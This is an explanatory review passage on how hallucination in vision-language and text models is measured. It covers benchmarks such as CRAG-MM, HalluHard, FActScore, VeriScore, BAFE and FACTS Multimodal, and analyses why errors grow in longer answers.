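They added random noise to the name or the picture and estimated how much each layer contributed to the resulting change in the answer. The backbones relied on early layers at the position of the name and on later layers at the end of the question. The LLaVA models relied only on the later layers. Gemma and Qwen used both, whether the entity was given as a name or as a picture.

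To see when recognition happens, the researchers trained a simple classifier (a "probe") on the model's internal numbers at each layer to identify which of 50 kinds of object a picture showed. In the LLaVA models, the probes did badly in the early layers and much better from the middle onwards, while in Gemma and Qwen they did well from the start. A probe shows that information is present at a layer, but not that the model uses it.

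The patching experiment comes closest to testing the cause. For each LLaVA model, Venhoff and colleagues took 100 questions that the model had got wrong and its backbone had got right. They recorded the outputs of the backbone's early MLPs as it read the name, then inserted them into the multimodal model as it processed the picture. This corrected 35% of the answers on average, compared with 16% when they inserted the same outputs at random positions. The position therefore mattered, but nearly two thirds of the errors remained even in the better version.

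One result fits the account less well. The researchers also fed the LLaVA models' own later-layer output for the picture back into earlier layers on a second pass. If these models simply recognise things too late, this should have given the early layers what they were missing, but it corrected only 13% of the answers, slightly fewer than random pasting did. Perhaps the late representation takes a form that the early layers can't use, in which case timing is only part of the problem.

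A simple remedy, for models capable of it, is to write down what the picture shows before answering. The name then enters the model as words, which the early layers can process. With a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, Pixtral Large rose from 56% to 71%, almost level with its backbone, which rose from 68% to 72%. GPT-4o matched its backbone at 79%, while LLaVA-1.5-7B fell slightly, from 19% to 18%. The backbones also improved, by one to seven points, so some of the gain comes from reasoning in general.

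Many current models reason this way by default, which may partly explain why Min and colleagues found so few errors after correct recognition. The experiment also changes how to interpret relative degradation in VisualSimpleQA. Wang and colleagues treat it as a measure of visual ability, but a model that recognises the chairs as Rococo and then fails to recall Paris would also score worse on it.

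### Questions with a mistake in them

Users also ask questions that contain errors, such as "In what year did this wooden bridge open?" about a steel arch. A good answer points out that the bridge is made of steel. Half of the KnowHal questions replace a true detail with a false one, and most models handle them badly. On knowledge questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 79.2% when the details were true and 27.6% when one was false, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 60.4% to 11.9%. The best of the 14 models on the questions with false details, Qwen-VL-Max, scored 37.7%, and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B scored 1.8%.

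Gemini 3 Flash did not necessarily hallucinate in the other 72.4% of its replies. A model that answers "1931" to the question about the wooden bridge fails to correct the user but gives the right year. Other failures do produce false statements. Li and colleagues describe stronger models attributing facts about a real entity to a made-up one. A judge model graded the replies. Human graders checked 300 of them, all from a single model, and agreed with the judge on 283.

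Models seem to do better when nothing about the question is familiar. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models 350 short text-only questions, some about invented things and some about obscure real ones, such as rarely cited papers and artworks in local galleries. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, the models tended to decline questions about invented things but often gave false answers about obscure ones. The researchers attribute this to training data that contains only fragments of information about obscure things, enough to prompt an answer but not enough to get it right. Something similar could happen with KnowHal's pictures, which show a real, recognisable thing even when the question about it is false.

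### Searching from a photo

A search tool can supply a year that the model never learned, but most search engines need a text query, and the user has sent a photo. *CRAG-MM* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from a team mostly at Meta, is a benchmark built around this difficulty. It contains about 7,900 images, 6,500 single questions and 2,000 longer conversations. About 6,200 of the images were taken through smart glasses, which brings blur, poor light and awkward angles. Some questions need only the image ("what brand is the milk"), but 89% need outside information, such as the price of a sofa on Amazon or whether the pictured dryer would work in Europe.

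The benchmark comes with two mock search tools so that every system searches the same material. One takes an image and searches a collection of 68,000 images, returning similar ones with facts about what they show. The other takes a text query and searches 800,000 web pages. Both collections include related but misleading material, such as pages about a Toyota when the question is about a Volkswagen.

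Finding the name is the weak point here too. The image collection covers 93% of the things the questions ask about, but searching with the whole photo finds the right one only 52% of the time, and cropping the photo by hand raises this to 58%. The text search does much better, with the needed facts in its top 50 results for an estimated 89% of the questions.

CRAG-MM's "truthfulness" score, like the net score in AA-Omniscience, is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. The instructions encouraged the models to say "I don't know" when unsure. The table shows results for single questions. The first four figures in each row are as published. The last is calculated from them and gives wrong answers as a share of attempted questions.

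| Model | Search tools | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Truthfulness | Wrong, of attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B | none | 28.2% | 39.1% | 32.8% | −4.6 | 54% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | image and web | 30.1% | 50.1% | 19.8% | 10.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | none | 36.6% | 38.0% | 25.4% | 11.2 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | image and web | 49.9% | 22.6% | 27.5% | 22.4 | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | none | 37.4% | 43.7% | 19.0% | 18.4 | 34% |
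| GPT-5 mini | image and web | 48.7% | 34.1% | 17.2% | 31.5 | 26% |

Without search, the best of these models answered 37% of the questions correctly and scored 18 for truthfulness. With both tools, all three models were more reliable when they answered. Gemini's wrong answers rose slightly as a share of all questions, but only because it attempted many more questions.

With web search, two of the three models gave fewer wrong answers than with no search. Wang and colleagues write that web search slightly increased hallucinations for all the models, but that is true only in comparison with image search alone, which barely helped Gemini and GPT-5 mini and made Llama decline 71% of the questions.

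The team also gave the questions to three commercial systems with their own search engines. The GPT-5 system answered 62.7% correctly, well above GPT-5 mini with the mock tools. But it declined to answer only 6.8% and got 30.5% wrong, so its truthfulness score of 32.2 was almost the same as GPT-5 mini's. A system based on Claude Sonnet got more wrong (48.5%) than right (45.7%). The comparison is rough because these systems may have searched better material than the mock tools offer, but it does show that access to a search engine doesn't make a model decline when the search doesn't return enough to answer the question.

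A contest based on CRAG-MM strongly discouraged guessing, because each wrong answer cancelled out a right one. The winning team's system got only 9.6% of single questions wrong, but it declined to answer 61.2% and answered just 29.3% correctly. *Multi-Stage Verification-Centric Framework for Mitigating Hallucination in Multi-Modal RAG* (Chen, Wongso and colleagues, 2025) describes another entry, which came third in one of the three tasks and was designed to avoid speculation because of the scoring rule. The system writes one answer with the search results and one without, checks whether the two agree, and then checks the facts again. Chen and colleagues added the last step because the agreement check had made the system too cautious. It often gave evasive replies in borderline cases, which risked losing some correct answers.

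Results on VC-VQA suggest roughly how much accuracy is lost to imperfect searching. Qwen3.6-27B answered 46.5% of the questions correctly from the picture alone, 54.8% with open-web search tools, and 86.7% when Ma and colleagues gave it the evidence. Without reverse image search, which finds web pages showing a similar picture, its accuracy with the web tools fell to 48.7%, barely better than with no search.

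Searching with the wrong tools can also make a model less accurate than not searching at all. On the questions about details visible only in another picture, Qwen3.6-27B scored 53.2% with no tools, but 30.8% with web tools that could not search for images by text. Ma and colleagues take this as proof that these questions need pictures.

### Misreporting a real source

A model can still make mistakes after it finds the right page. Even with the evidence supplied, Gemini 3.1 Pro got about 10% of the VC-VQA questions wrong. Some of these errors come from combining information across pictures. The model was right 94.8% of the time when asked directly about the picture that contained the answer, but 86.4% of the time when it had to connect that picture with a different one from the user.

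The most detailed evidence on this step comes from text-only models. HalluHard, a benchmark by Fan and colleagues, starts from 950 questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. After each question is answered, a second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The model under test must give a source for its factual claims. For all topics except programming, a judge model splits the answers into claims, looks up each source and reads the full text where it can. It checks whether each cited source exists as described and whether it supports the claim.

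One of their examples is a claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge", citing the paper by Wei and colleagues. The paper exists, but SimpleQA's question writers avoided questions whose answers would change over time. A reader who checked only that the paper was real would miss the error.

Fan and colleagues count a claim as a hallucination if it fails either check, so a true claim counts if the cited source doesn't support it. This gives higher rates than checking only whether claims are true. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate, averaged over all four topics, was about 60% without web search and about 30% with it. The 30% rate was the lowest of any model they tested in early 2026.

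Search fixed one problem much more thoroughly than the other. The Decoder gives the breakdown for questions about research papers:

| Model | Web search | Source missing or wrongly described | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | off | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | on | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | on | 6.4% | 51.6% |

With search on, Claude Opus 4.5 seldom invented a source, but more than a quarter of its claims went beyond what the source supported. If both columns cover the same claims, at least three quarters of those unsupported claims cited a real source, as did at least seven eighths of GPT-5.2 Thinking's. The right-hand column is less certain because, on a sample of about 120 claims, the judge model agreed with human annotators 97% of the time on whether a source was real, but 87.9% of the time on whether it supported the claim.

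Some of the material a model combines is its own earlier text. In HalluHard, error rates rose in later turns of the conversation on every topic except programming, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references from the first turn reappeared later. The model receives the whole conversation as input, with nothing marking the errors in it. If the model misidentifies the photo as the Pellan Bridge in its first reply, it may well search for that name when the user asks who designed the bridge.

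Images, video and audio make sources harder to check, because a citation has to point to a place or a moment. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced MURGAT, a benchmark in which models are expected to cite a segment of a video, such as the audio from 0:42 to 0:46, for each statement that someone could check by watching or listening. Human annotators judged whether the cited segments supported the claims.

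Correct answers often came with poor citations. On Video-MMMU, a set of questions that often depend on charts and other detailed visuals, Gemini 3 Pro answered 86% correctly. But it gave citations for only 59.7% of the checkable sentences, and those citations scored 24.8 out of 100 for supporting its claims. On another set, WorldSense, it answered fewer questions correctly (60%) but scored 61.6 for its citations. The citation scores rest on only ten questions from each set. The accuracy figures must come from a larger sample, since 86% is not a possible score on ten questions.

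A claim with a wrong timestamp may still be true, but the user can't quickly check it, which was the reason for asking for a citation. Wan and colleagues noticed that the larger models often invented details of place or time to keep the account flowing, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed closer to the video by describing it briefly, shot by shot. When they separated the reasoning from the writing of citations, their combined citation score rose by 9.6 points on average, but answers to complex questions often became less accurate.

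## Measuring hallucination in detailed answers

Detailed answers often mix true and false claims within a single sentence. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) checked biographies written by ChatGPT and found an average of 4.4 claims per sentence. About 40% of the sentences mixed claims that Wikipedia supported with claims that it didn't.

Grading such an answer as right or wrong loses most of this detail. Researchers instead check each claim separately or compare the answer with a rubric, which is a list of facts that people wrote in advance. They developed the claim-by-claim methods described here on text-only tasks, while the rubric test uses images.

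### Checking an answer claim by claim

Suppose a model recognises the Marrowick Bridge and writes: "The Marrowick Bridge is an elegant structure. It opened in 1931 and is 480 metres long." The year is right, but the bridge is 420 metres long. Claim-by-claim scoring takes five steps, and a language model usually carries out most of them.

1. Split the answer into claims. Here there are three: the bridge is elegant, it opened in 1931, and it is 480 metres long.
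2. Make each claim self-contained. Nobody can look up "it opened in 1931" without knowing what "it" is, so the claim becomes "The Marrowick Bridge opened in 1931".
3. Find evidence for each claim, from an encyclopedia or a web search.
4. Give a verdict. A judge model reads the claim next to the evidence and decides whether the evidence supports it.
5. Combine the verdicts into a score, usually factual precision, the share of claims that are supported.

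This answer contains one factual error however its claims are counted, but its precision varies. "Elegant" is an opinion, which evidence can't confirm or refute. Counting it as a claim gives one supported claim in three, a precision of 33%, while dropping it gives one in two, or 50%. If the splitter also extracts "the Marrowick Bridge is a bridge", precision without the opinion rises to 67%.

### FActScore and SAFE

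FActScore established this approach in 2023. Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. A language model proposed a list of claims for each biography and annotators corrected it. A second group then labelled each claim as supported by English Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant to the request. For an answer with N claims, of which S are supported:

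Factual precision = S ÷ N

A system's FActScore is its average precision over the requests it answered, so abstentions do not affect it. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%.

Some of the claims labeled "irrelevant" had nothing to do with the person, and others depended on an earlier unsupported claim. The published percentages add up only if irrelevant claims are counted in N, where they lower the score just as unsupported ones do. PerplexityAI often copied irrelevant search results into its answers. Without the irrelevant claims, its precision would have been about 85% instead of 71.5%, and ChatGPT's about 65%.

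Checking one answer by hand cost $4, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, in which a program retrieves Wikipedia passages and a language model judges each claim against them. It assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims are equally important, and that the source does not conflict with itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, lists the same assumptions. Treating all claims as equally important does not suit a question like "What is this bridge?", because an error in the bridge's name counts no more than an error in its shade of green.

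SAFE, a method from 2024, uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia, so it can check claims about things that have no Wikipedia page. According to *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), SAFE splits an answer into claims, then rewrites each claim to be self-contained, checks that it is relevant, writes a search query, runs the search, and gives a verdict. By default, it repeats the query and search steps five times per claim.

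SAFE reused FActScore's instructions for splitting an answer with little change, although they were written for biographies. On other kinds of text, they can produce odd claims. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) shows SAFE extracting "3.2 is a number" and "My grandpa assembled a TV". SAFE also split one statement about Longwood House, Napoleon's home on Saint Helena, into four overlapping claims: that the house is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. An error or a correct fact in such a statement can be counted several times. SAFE's relevance check also removed some claims that were worth checking.

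### Unsupported does not always mean false

VeriScore, which Song and colleagues proposed instead, extracts only verifiable claims and leaves out opinions, advice and fiction. They define a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state, with the details, such as time and place, that a reader needs to identify it. VeriScore processes the answer one sentence at a time, using up to three sentences before and one after as context. This lets it replace pronouns with the names they refer to while extracting claims, without a separate rewriting step.

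Song and colleagues compared the two methods by showing three people the claims that each method had extracted from the same texts. In 360 judgments, the raters preferred SAFE's list only 26 times. As expected, VeriScore's extractor also found few verifiable claims in fiction. It extracted 0.03 per sentence from stories written by GPT-4, compared with 2.31 from GPT-4's continuations of non-fiction books. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster successor, uses the same definition of a verifiable claim.

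Some claims cannot be split into parts and checked separately. One answer stated that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as a martial artist. A checker could confirm both the victory and the reputation without learning whether the victory solidified the reputation.

Judging the claims is harder still. VeriScore searches Google for each claim and gives the judge model up to ten results. When Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims this way, the search results supported 176 (55%), contradicted only 9 (2.8%), and did not settle the other 135. One of the unsettled claims is that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. No search result mentioned both the period and the stuffed tigers, so the claim could be either true or false.

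VeriScore labels both contradicted claims and claims it could not settle as "unsupported". The hallucination rate in this sample is 45% if every unsupported claim counts as a hallucination, but 2.8% if only contradicted claims count. The true share of false claims presumably lies in between, and finding it would require better searching. Comparing two published hallucination rates therefore requires knowing how each test treated claims it could not settle.

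### Wikipedia first, then the web

Zhao and colleagues designed BAFE to test whether longer answers are less accurate. A judge model first compares each claim with a Wikipedia page. If the page doesn't support the claim, BAFE rewrites the claim to be self-contained, runs one Google search, and has the judge model check the claim against the results. A claim that fails both checks counts as an error.

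The second check matters because a true claim is often missing from the page about the answer's main subject. A biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty might mention that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. Flaherty's Wikipedia page doesn't name the director, so FActScore would mark the claim as unsupported, although the film's own page confirms it.

To compare the three methods, Zhao and colleagues had three people check 786 claims from biographies and treated the majority verdict as correct. The checkers could use the whole internet.

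| Method | Agreement with human raters | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

BAFE agreed with people more often than SAFE did, and it ran far fewer searches. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a Wikipedia page gives the judge more context than search snippets do, and that repeated searches mostly return duplicates and noise.

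The 70% for FActScore can be consistent with Min and colleagues' finding that the best automatic version for each system came within two percentage points of the human score. Their annotators looked only at Wikipedia, so they too would have marked the claim about Hackford as unsupported if they had read only Flaherty's page. Min and colleagues also compared average scores, in which wrongly accepted claims offset wrongly rejected ones. An automatic checker can therefore estimate a model's precision well and still be unreliable about any particular claim.

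If the human majority was right, BAFE misjudged about one claim in nine. It runs a web search only on claims that fail its Wikipedia check, so the search can reverse the rejection of a true claim but cannot catch a false claim that passed. Like FActScore, BAFE also treats every statement as verifiable, which suits biographies better than advice or explanation.

### How much detail should a score reward?

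A model can raise its factual precision by saying less, which is a weakness of the measure. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that correctly reports that she lost her place in the line of succession but never explains how she regained it and became queen. Every claim in the biography could be true even though it omits a central part of her story.

Answers with the same precision can also contain very different numbers of errors. In the 2023 tests, two small models, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, both had a precision of around 40%. Alpaca's biographies averaged 17 claims and Vicuna's 46, so a typical Vicuna biography contained roughly 27 unsupported claims, compared with 10 in Alpaca's. Vicuna's also contained more than twice as many supported claims. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the number of claims and the share of abstentions alongside the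 score.

SAFE and VeriScore instead combine precision with a measure called recall. Measuring recall properly would require a list of everything the answer should contain, and for an open question there isn't one. The makers of these methods chose a number, K, and gave full recall to any answer with at least K supported claims:

Recall up to K = S ÷ K, or 1 if S is larger than K

F1 at K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

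The second formula is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and the score is zero if the answer has no supported claims. The score is low when either measure is low, so a model needs both high precision and high recall to score well.

A short answer might make 10 claims, all correct, while a long one makes 70, of which 60 are correct. Song and colleagues used K = 26 for biographies.

| | Short answer (10 of 10 right) | Long answer (60 of 70 right) |
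|---|---|---|
| Factual precision | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| F1 at K = 10 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| F1 at K = 26 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| F1 at K = 64 | 0.27 | 0.90 |

With K = 10, the short answer scores higher. With K = 64, it scores less than a third as much as the long answer, because its 10 supported claims are only 16% of 64. The ranking changes between K = 11 and K = 12, although the answers stay the same and the long one contains ten false claims.

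Choosing K therefore means deciding how much detail a good answer should have. For each kind of prompt, Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims that the program extracted from all the models' answers. The values ranged from 11 for everyday chatbot conversations to 32 for LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for long factual answers. Of the values they used, the short answer in the table would win only at 11. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses VeriScore with GPT-5 as the judge, sets K to the median number of supported claims instead, which will usually be lower.

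Either way, K depends on which models are compared. If the testers add several wordy models, K rises, and a model that writes brief answers gets a lower score for the same text. In Song and colleagues' results, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 16 sentences per answer and scored 56.0, whereas the November version averaged about 9 and scored 43.5. They attribute the lower score to the shorter answers and call it debatable whether a test should always prefer longer ones.

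F1 at K can also reward guessing. While an answer has no more than K supported claims, the formula simplifies to 2S ÷ (N + K), where S is the number of supported claims and N is the total number of claims. As with SimpleQA's F-score, adding a detail then raises the expected score if its chance of being right is more than half the current score. At K = 64, the short answer scores 0.27, so adding any detail with more than about a 14% chance of being right would raise its expected score. At K = 10, the same answer already has full marks, so a doubtful detail can only lower its score. Once an answer has at least K supported claims, another claim helps only if it is more likely to be right than the answer's average claim.

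Recall up to K also counts any supported claim, whether or not the user needed it. An answer about the Marrowick Bridge could reach K with facts about the river and the town without mentioning when the bridge opened.

### Why a photo makes checking harder

None of these methods uses images. Suppose a model mistakes the Marrowick Bridge for the Pellan Bridge and replies: "This is the Pellan Bridge, which is painted green. It opened in 1958. Ilse Orme designed it, and it is 610 metres long."

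The program would make the claims self-contained by adding the name from the reply, producing "The Pellan Bridge opened in 1958", which is true. The claims about the designer and the length would pass in the same way, and so would the claim about the colour if the Pellan Bridge is green too. The statement "this is the Pellan Bridge" means nothing without the photo, so a method that keeps only verifiable claims might well drop it. The reply could then get a factual precision of 100%, although four of its five claims are false of the bridge in the photo.

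A checker for answers about images therefore needs either the image or information about what it shows. FACTS Multimodal, the image test that Cheng and colleagues introduced in December 2025, provides both.

### Grading against a rubric

FACTS Multimodal has 711 public questions and 811 private ones. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), the data-science platform Kaggle holds the private questions and runs the tests, which makes it harder for developers to train on the answers.

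For each question, annotators wrote a rubric and sorted its facts into two groups. Essential facts are those that a satisfactory answer has to include. Non-essential facts are relevant context that an answer may leave out. A judge model then gives two verdicts:

- Coverage: does the reply include the essential facts?
- No-Contradiction: is the reply free of claims that contradict the rubric, common knowledge or the image?

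A reply counts as accurate only if it passes both. Non-essential facts can't earn a reply anything, but getting one wrong can fail it.

The reply about the alphabet mural failed in this way. It covered the four essential facts (the first nine letters, the white A to G, the yellow H and I that spell "hi", and the white brick wall), but it misdescribed the artist's name, a non-essential fact that it could have left out. If the reply had made 20 claims and the only two errors were the place and colour of the name, its factual precision would have been 90%, but in FACTS Multimodal it scores zero. The question had asked for an elaborate description, so the model had good reason to go into detail.

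The locomotive reply named the engine correctly but missed the year, so it covered one of the two essential facts, or 50%. It also correctly placed the engine at the National Museum of Mexican Railways, but that fact was listed as non-essential and earned no credit. A claim-by-claim checker would have looked up the reply's dates for the model line (1939) and this engine (1945) separately, and might have found support for one or both. The rubric allowed only 1949, so the judge treated both as contradictions. "Introduced" could mean several things here, and a SimpleQA question writer would have had to specify which one was meant.

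The contradiction verdict is stricter than the coverage verdict. Cheng and colleagues set the pass threshold for coverage at 50% of the essential facts, so a reply can pass with some of them missing (they don't specify what happens at exactly half). A single contradiction fails the contradiction verdict. Once a reply has the essential facts, adding more can only lower its chance of passing both verdicts, whereas it can raise F1 when K is high.

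But the No-Contradiction verdict is lenient about claims the judge can't verify. The locomotive reply also said that the Mexican railway had bought the engine in 1964, which isn't in the rubric and is hardly common knowledge. An invented purchase date would probably pass in FACTS Multimodal, whereas VeriScore would count it as unsupported unless a search confirmed it. A model that makes up obscure details could therefore look much better on FACTS Multimodal than on VeriScore.

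### Results on FACTS Multimodal

In December 2025, no model gave an accurate reply to even half of the questions. Cheng and colleagues tested 15 models, and these are six of them:

| Model | Coverage | No-Contradiction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7% | 58.8% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.4% | 57.3% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5 | 59.9% | 64.7% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.8% | 65.1% | 41.5% |
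| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 51.1% | 39.2% |
| Grok 4 | 57.8% | 32.0% | 25.7% |

The accuracy figures have margins of error of three to four points, so the order of the top three is uncertain. Grok 4's score is too far below the others for the margin of error to explain. The judge model also makes some mistakes on verdicts of both kinds.

Subtracting the No-Contradiction score from 100% gives the share of replies with at least one contradiction. It was 41% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 35% for GPT-5 and 68% for Grok 4. These are hallucination rates per reply. They don't measure how many of the claims in each reply were false, so they can't be compared with one minus a FActScore.

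Cheng and colleagues point out that Gemini models cover more of the essential facts, while GPT models contradict less. Subtracting accuracy from each of the other two columns makes this easier to see. Accurate replies pass both tests, so the subtraction leaves only the replies that passed one.

| Model | Passed both | Covered the facts but had a contradiction | No contradiction but missed too many facts | Failed both |
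|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.9% | 20.8% | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| GPT-5 | 44.1% | 15.8% | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Grok 4 | 25.7% | 32.1% | 6.3% | 35.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 have similar accuracy but fail in different ways. When replies failed on only one verdict, Gemini's usually included the main facts along with an error, while GPT-5's more often left too much out. Replies that combine the main facts with an error are the most troublesome for readers because they look complete. Among replies that covered the essential facts, 31% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's also contained a contradiction, compared with 26% of GPT-5's and 56% of Grok 4's.

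Among OpenAI's models, only GPT-4.1 and the three GPT-5 models scored higher on No-Contradiction than on Coverage. Its o3 and o4-mini scored higher on Coverage, like the models from Google, Anthropic and xAI. We can't tell from the scores alone whether Gemini covers more because it writes longer replies.

All the models tested came out in 2025, and the FACTS scores developers published in 2026 are hard to compare with these results. *GLM-5V-Turbo* (2026), a report from Z.ai and Tsinghua University, gives "Facts" scores of 58.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo and 57.8 for Kimi K2.5. It lists them under multimodal tool use but cites a 2024 FACTS page, which predates the image test. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026), reports 40.6% for that model, but this is an average over all four FACTS tests, three of which use no images. Even the averages may not be comparable, since the same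 card gives GPT-5 mini an average of 33.7%, while Cheng and colleagues reported 45.9%.

An average over the four tests is also a poor guide to the FACTS Multimodal score. Another of the tests, FACTS Parametric, asks short text-only questions that models must answer from stored knowledge. GPT-5 scored 55.8% on it and GPT-5 mini only 16.0%, yet they were less than three points apart on the image questions in FACTS Multimodal. Gemini 3 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 13 points on stored knowledge but did no better on images. Many of the image questions involve describing a scene or reading a chart, where knowing more about the world may not help much.

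## Why errors grow as answers get longer

Longer answers usually contain more errors, partly because they make more claims and partly because each claim is more likely to be false. Researchers have proposed several explanations for this drop in accuracy, but their most careful experiments use text-only biographies or plain descriptions of images, not questions that need both an image and outside knowledge.

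### More claims, more chances to be wrong

Suppose an answer makes n claims, and each one has the same probability p of being false, whatever happens with the others. Then:

Chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Here 1 − p is the chance that one claim is right, and (1 − p)^n is the chance that all n are. If each claim about the Marrowick Bridge has a 5% chance of being false, an answer with five claims has a 23% chance of containing an error, and an answer with fifty has a 92% chance. A test that fails a whole reply for one false claim, as the No-Contradiction verdict in FACTS Multimodal does, will therefore fail longer replies more often, even if their claims are equally accurate.

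*From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (Han, Cho and Hong, 2026) gives both rates for image captions by LLaVA-1.5, an older open model. Of the objects named in the captions, 7.1% were not in the picture, but 22% of the captions named at least one such object. The paper's remedy cuts a caption off at the first sentence that the image does not support well enough. This halved the share of captions with a false object, to 11%, but the share of named objects that were false fell only to 5.8%. By the formula, that drop alone would have lowered the share of captions with a false object only to about 18%, so most of the improvement probably came from naming fewer objects.

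The formula assumes that errors are independent, but they often come in groups. Mistaking the Marrowick Bridge for the Pellan Bridge produced four false claims, and an obscure person's biography may contain ten errors while a film star's contains none. For the same average number of errors, grouping concentrates them in fewer answers, so the formula tends to overstate how many answers contain an error.

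### Accuracy per claim also falls

Zhao and colleagues tested whether accuracy itself depends on length by asking GPT-4o for text-only biographies of 183 people and varying only the requested length, from about 100 words to about 500. They scored the claims with BAFE, their own checker. Factual precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at around 500. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus and the Boston Tea Party, precision was higher and fell less, from 98.1% to 96.9%.

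The table shows these percentages as numbers of errors, assuming that a 100-word biography makes 15 claims and a 500-word one makes 75. The middle column shows how many errors the long biography would have if it were as accurate as the short one.

| | 15 claims, 94.5% precision | 75 claims, 94.5% precision | 75 claims, 90.5% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors | 0.8 | 4.1 | 7.1 |
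| Chance of at least one error | 57% | 98.6% | over 99.9% |

The long biography contains 7.1 errors on average. Of these, 4.1 would occur even at the short one's precision, and the lower precision adds the other three. These proportions depend only on the two error rates (5.5% and 9.5%), but the totals also depend on the assumed number of claims, which is probably too low. In another of the experiments, the biographies averaged 60.4 claims after the first sentence, and an example from it is only about 250 words long.

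Under the same assumption, the expected number of errors in the descriptions of other subjects rises from 0.3 to 2.3. Precision would have to be about 99.1% for a 75-claim answer to have an even chance of containing no errors.

Most of the fall in precision comes early. Assuming the longer biographies kept the claims of the shorter ones and added new ones at the same density, the second hundred words were about 90% accurate and the last three hundred about 89%. Another experiment found a similar pattern by sentence, with support for 97.1% of the claims in the first sentence, 92.0% in the second, and 90.8% in later sentences. The biographies seem to open with very safe claims, such as who the person is and what they are known for, and then stay fairly steady at about 90% accuracy. Overall precision keeps falling because the safe opening makes up a shrinking share of the answer.

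### Do early errors cause later ones?

A language model takes its own earlier text as input, so a false claim near the start could lead to more false claims later. Zhao and colleagues call this error propagation and tested it in two ways.

They began by marking each claim in a biography 1 if BAFE found no support for it and 0 otherwise, then measured how strongly each mark correlated with the mark on each of the next eight claims. The correlation was about 0.1 for neighbouring claims, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one, and close to zero for claims further apart. GPT-3.5-Turbo also had a correlation of about 0.1 between neighbouring claims, and Llama-3.1-8B had 0.18.

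Zhao and colleagues describe the effect as weak and short-lived, but it isn't trivial for the next claim. If 9% of claims are false overall, a correlation of 0.1 means that about 18% of claims that follow a false one are also false, compared with 8% of those that follow a true one. The method probably explains some of this difference, because neighbouring claims often come from the same sentence, and the checker may have split one mistake into two claims.

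The researchers also introduced errors on purpose. GPT-4o wrote a biography, and they had its first sentence made false, for example by changing Harrison Ford's birth date from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943. The model then wrote the rest of the biography twice, once from each version of the opening.

| First sentence | Precision of first sentence | Precision of second sentence | Precision of everything after the first |
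|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 92.0% | 90.8% |
| Altered | 83.0% | 91.5% | 91.2% |

After an altered opening sentence, the second sentence was half a point less accurate, but the rest of the biography as a whole was slightly more accurate. For example, one altered sentence placed the radio host Mike Trivisonno in Cincinnati instead of Cleveland. The model went straight on to describe his show in Cleveland, and it left out his date of birth, which it had got wrong in the original version.

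These errors were fairly mild, since most claims in the altered sentences were still true and few other claims depend on a birth date. The prompt also named the person, so the model always had the right subject, whereas a model that mistakes the Marrowick Bridge for the Pellan Bridge has the wrong subject from the start. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that recognition errors are harmless to the rest of an answer.

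Small text-only models show a stronger pattern. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) tested 16 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on 600 topics from Wikipedia. They asked five questions about each topic, first one at a time and then all in one prompt. In the combined prompt, the models answered 51.3% of the first questions correctly but only 30.1% of the fifth. They got the next question right 57% of the time after four right answers in a row, and 24% of the time after three wrong ones.

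These streaks don't show that one error causes the next. Half of the topics came from rarely viewed Wikipedia pages, and a model that knows nothing about a topic will get all five questions wrong in any order. The statistical test by Zhao and colleagues avoids this problem by comparing each claim with the average for the same biography. The decline from the first question to the fifth may also have occurred because the language model that wrote the questions from each article tended to put the easier ones first.

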